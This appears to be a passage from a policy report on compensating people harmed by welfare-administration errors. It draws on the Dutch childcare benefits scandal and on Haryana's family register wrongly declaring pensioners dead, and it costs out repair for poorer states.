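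By the end of 2025 the government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims, according to the ministry's written answers to parliament's finance committee (Vaste commissie voor Financiën, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2026). This is many more than the 26,000 wrongful flags that the World Bank reports, because it covers more years and more kinds of mistreatment. Some families also had children taken into care. The government had promised to re-examine those cases, but EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reports that in September it was not doing so for the time being.

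Since December 2020 each recognised victim has been entitled to at least €30,000. The office gave applicants a quick first check and later a full assessment. At the first check it turned down 14,805 parents whom it recognised after the full assessment, about a third of all the parents it eventually recognised. The office finished nearly all the full assessments only at the end of 2025. By then judges had ordered it 17,937 times to decide a case by a set date, and it had missed 14,083 of those deadlines. It owed parents a penalty for these delays, but in June 2026 the highest administrative court concluded that the penalties no longer had any effect.

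Parents who lost more than the basic payment covers can claim further damages, and more than 20,000 had done so by June 2026. The committee that first handled these claims would have needed another ten to twenty years, so the ministry now offers two faster routes. Parents can list their losses on a government website and receive an offer based on fixed amounts, or tell their story to a foundation, which works out the sum on the same principles. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that the website can make an offer within a month and the foundation takes three times as long, yet four in five parents choose the foundation. Many may want someone to hear what happened, or may not trust another government form. The foundation completes about 300 claims a month but would need to complete 675 to meet the government's target of the end of 2027.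 By October the government was likely to miss that target, and a year's delay would cost about €200 million, according to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026).

The repair operation had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, and the government has budgeted a total of €11.3 billion. The total budget is about €258,000 for each recognised parent, but the average payment after a full assessment is €40,400. The rest pays for debts, further damages, help for children and former partners, and the operation itself.

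Some of the money may have gone to the wrong people. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). NRC relied on seven people closely involved in the assessments and on internal emails and memos. If these sources are right, nearly half of the recognised victims should not have qualified, and those people received at least €600 million in basic payments.

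Palmen called the report inaccurate and incomplete. The dispute is largely about parents whose benefit the office stopped because they had not answered its letters. She says the postal records show only that the office sent a standard letter, not whether or how the parent replied. Finding out would require repeating every assessment, which she refuses to do because the government promised parents they could keep the money. Her decision is defensible, but it leaves the number unknown. A ministry that keeps a copy of every notice and reply is much more likely to be able to settle such a question from its own files.

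### Haryana's living dead

In the Indian state of Haryana, the error was in a register that many offices share. The state gives each family a number linked to its records of births, deaths, property and income, and since 2020 has required that number for every welfare scheme. Pulitzer Center's *In India, an Algorithm Declares Them Dead* (2024) reports that Dhuli Chand, aged 102, lost his monthly pension of 2,750 rupees ($33) because the register listed him as dead. His family went to the district offices at least ten times. He got his pension back only after he rode to meet officials in September 2022 in a mock wedding procession, with a band and a placard announcing that he was alive.

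A year later the chief minister said the state had halted 63,353 old-age pensions because of the register and had since found 44,050 of those people eligible. That is 70 percent, so re-checking just 20 of the halted pensions would probably have revealed about 14 errors.

The government did not explain whether its clerks or its software had caused the errors. Some errors began before the data reached the register. *One ID Many Benefits* reports that when Navin Kumar's father died, an office issued the death certificate in the son's name. Better software would not have helped him, since the certificate itself was wrong. In another case, an official told The Tribune that the register did not contain a pensioner's updated identity record (*Pension predicament digital system fails elderly citizens*).

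Correcting the register did not always correct the copies of its data in other databases. Ram Chander and his wife lost their pensions in March 2022 when the register listed them both as dead. By July it listed them as alive, but another government database still listed them as dead, and each office sent him to the other. Their pensions restarted about six months after they stopped. To prevent this, a ministry needs a list of every database that receives the register's data. One named official should send each correction to all of them, then look the person up in each to check that the record has changed.

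Claimants also had to do most of the work of getting errors corrected. The Tribune reports that Bala Devi swore two affidavits that she was alive but did not get her pension back, and that officials corrected her record only when she went to a public complaints session. *Companies Gain, Elders Lose* (Pulitzer Center, 2025) reports that pensioners in neighbouring Rajasthan have died while waiting for a correction.

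Haryana had good reason to want a shared register. Haryana Assembly (2023) records that in under nine months the state used it to grant 39,175 old-age pensions to people it had identified as eligible, without waiting for them to apply. Scrapping the register would end these grants. A simpler safeguard would be to let the register start a pension automatically, with the person's consent, but never stop one until somebody has called or visited the recipient.

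Repair should also be far easier in Haryana than in the Netherlands. Haryana can quickly establish that a person is alive, and it knows exactly how much it failed to pay. The Dutch office has to judge how officials treated a parent ten years ago and how that affected her health, job and home.

### Whether a poor state can afford repair

A government that cannot afford an evaluation team cannot spend €258,000 on each victim. Its finance minister may also object that compensating people for past harm would take money from those who need help now.

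But most of the five steps are not compensation. The state already owed the missed payments by law. If each of the 44,050 Haryana pensioners whose pensions were wrongly halted missed six months of payments, the state owed them $8.7 million, the same amount it would have spent without the mistake. Cancelling a false debt costs the ministry only money it was never entitled to collect.

A poor state may have to limit compensation for other losses, such as interest on a loan or an eviction. It could add one month's benefit for every three months missed and pay it automatically with the arrears. In the running example, someone who missed six months would receive $120 in arrears and $40 in compensation. A flat rate is unfair to a family that lost its home, so the ministry also needs a separate way to compensate people for a short list of serious losses, with a fixed annual budget. The Dutch government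 now does something similar, reserving individual calculation mainly for parents whose losses of certain kinds, such as income, medical costs or a home, exceed the fixed amounts.

If the ministry pays the people its logs identify instead of inviting everyone to apply, it avoids much of the difficulty the Dutch had. Victims don't have to prove they are victims, and few other people can join the queue. The ministry should still accept claims from people the logs don't identify, but it will probably have far fewer to assess.

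Finding errors early can save a ministry more than the re-checks cost. Suppose a ministry wrongly suspends $20 monthly payments to another 150 people each month. If it finds the fault after one month, it owes them $3,000. If it takes a year, it owes 11,700 missed payments, or $234,000, while a year of re-checks costs $36,000.
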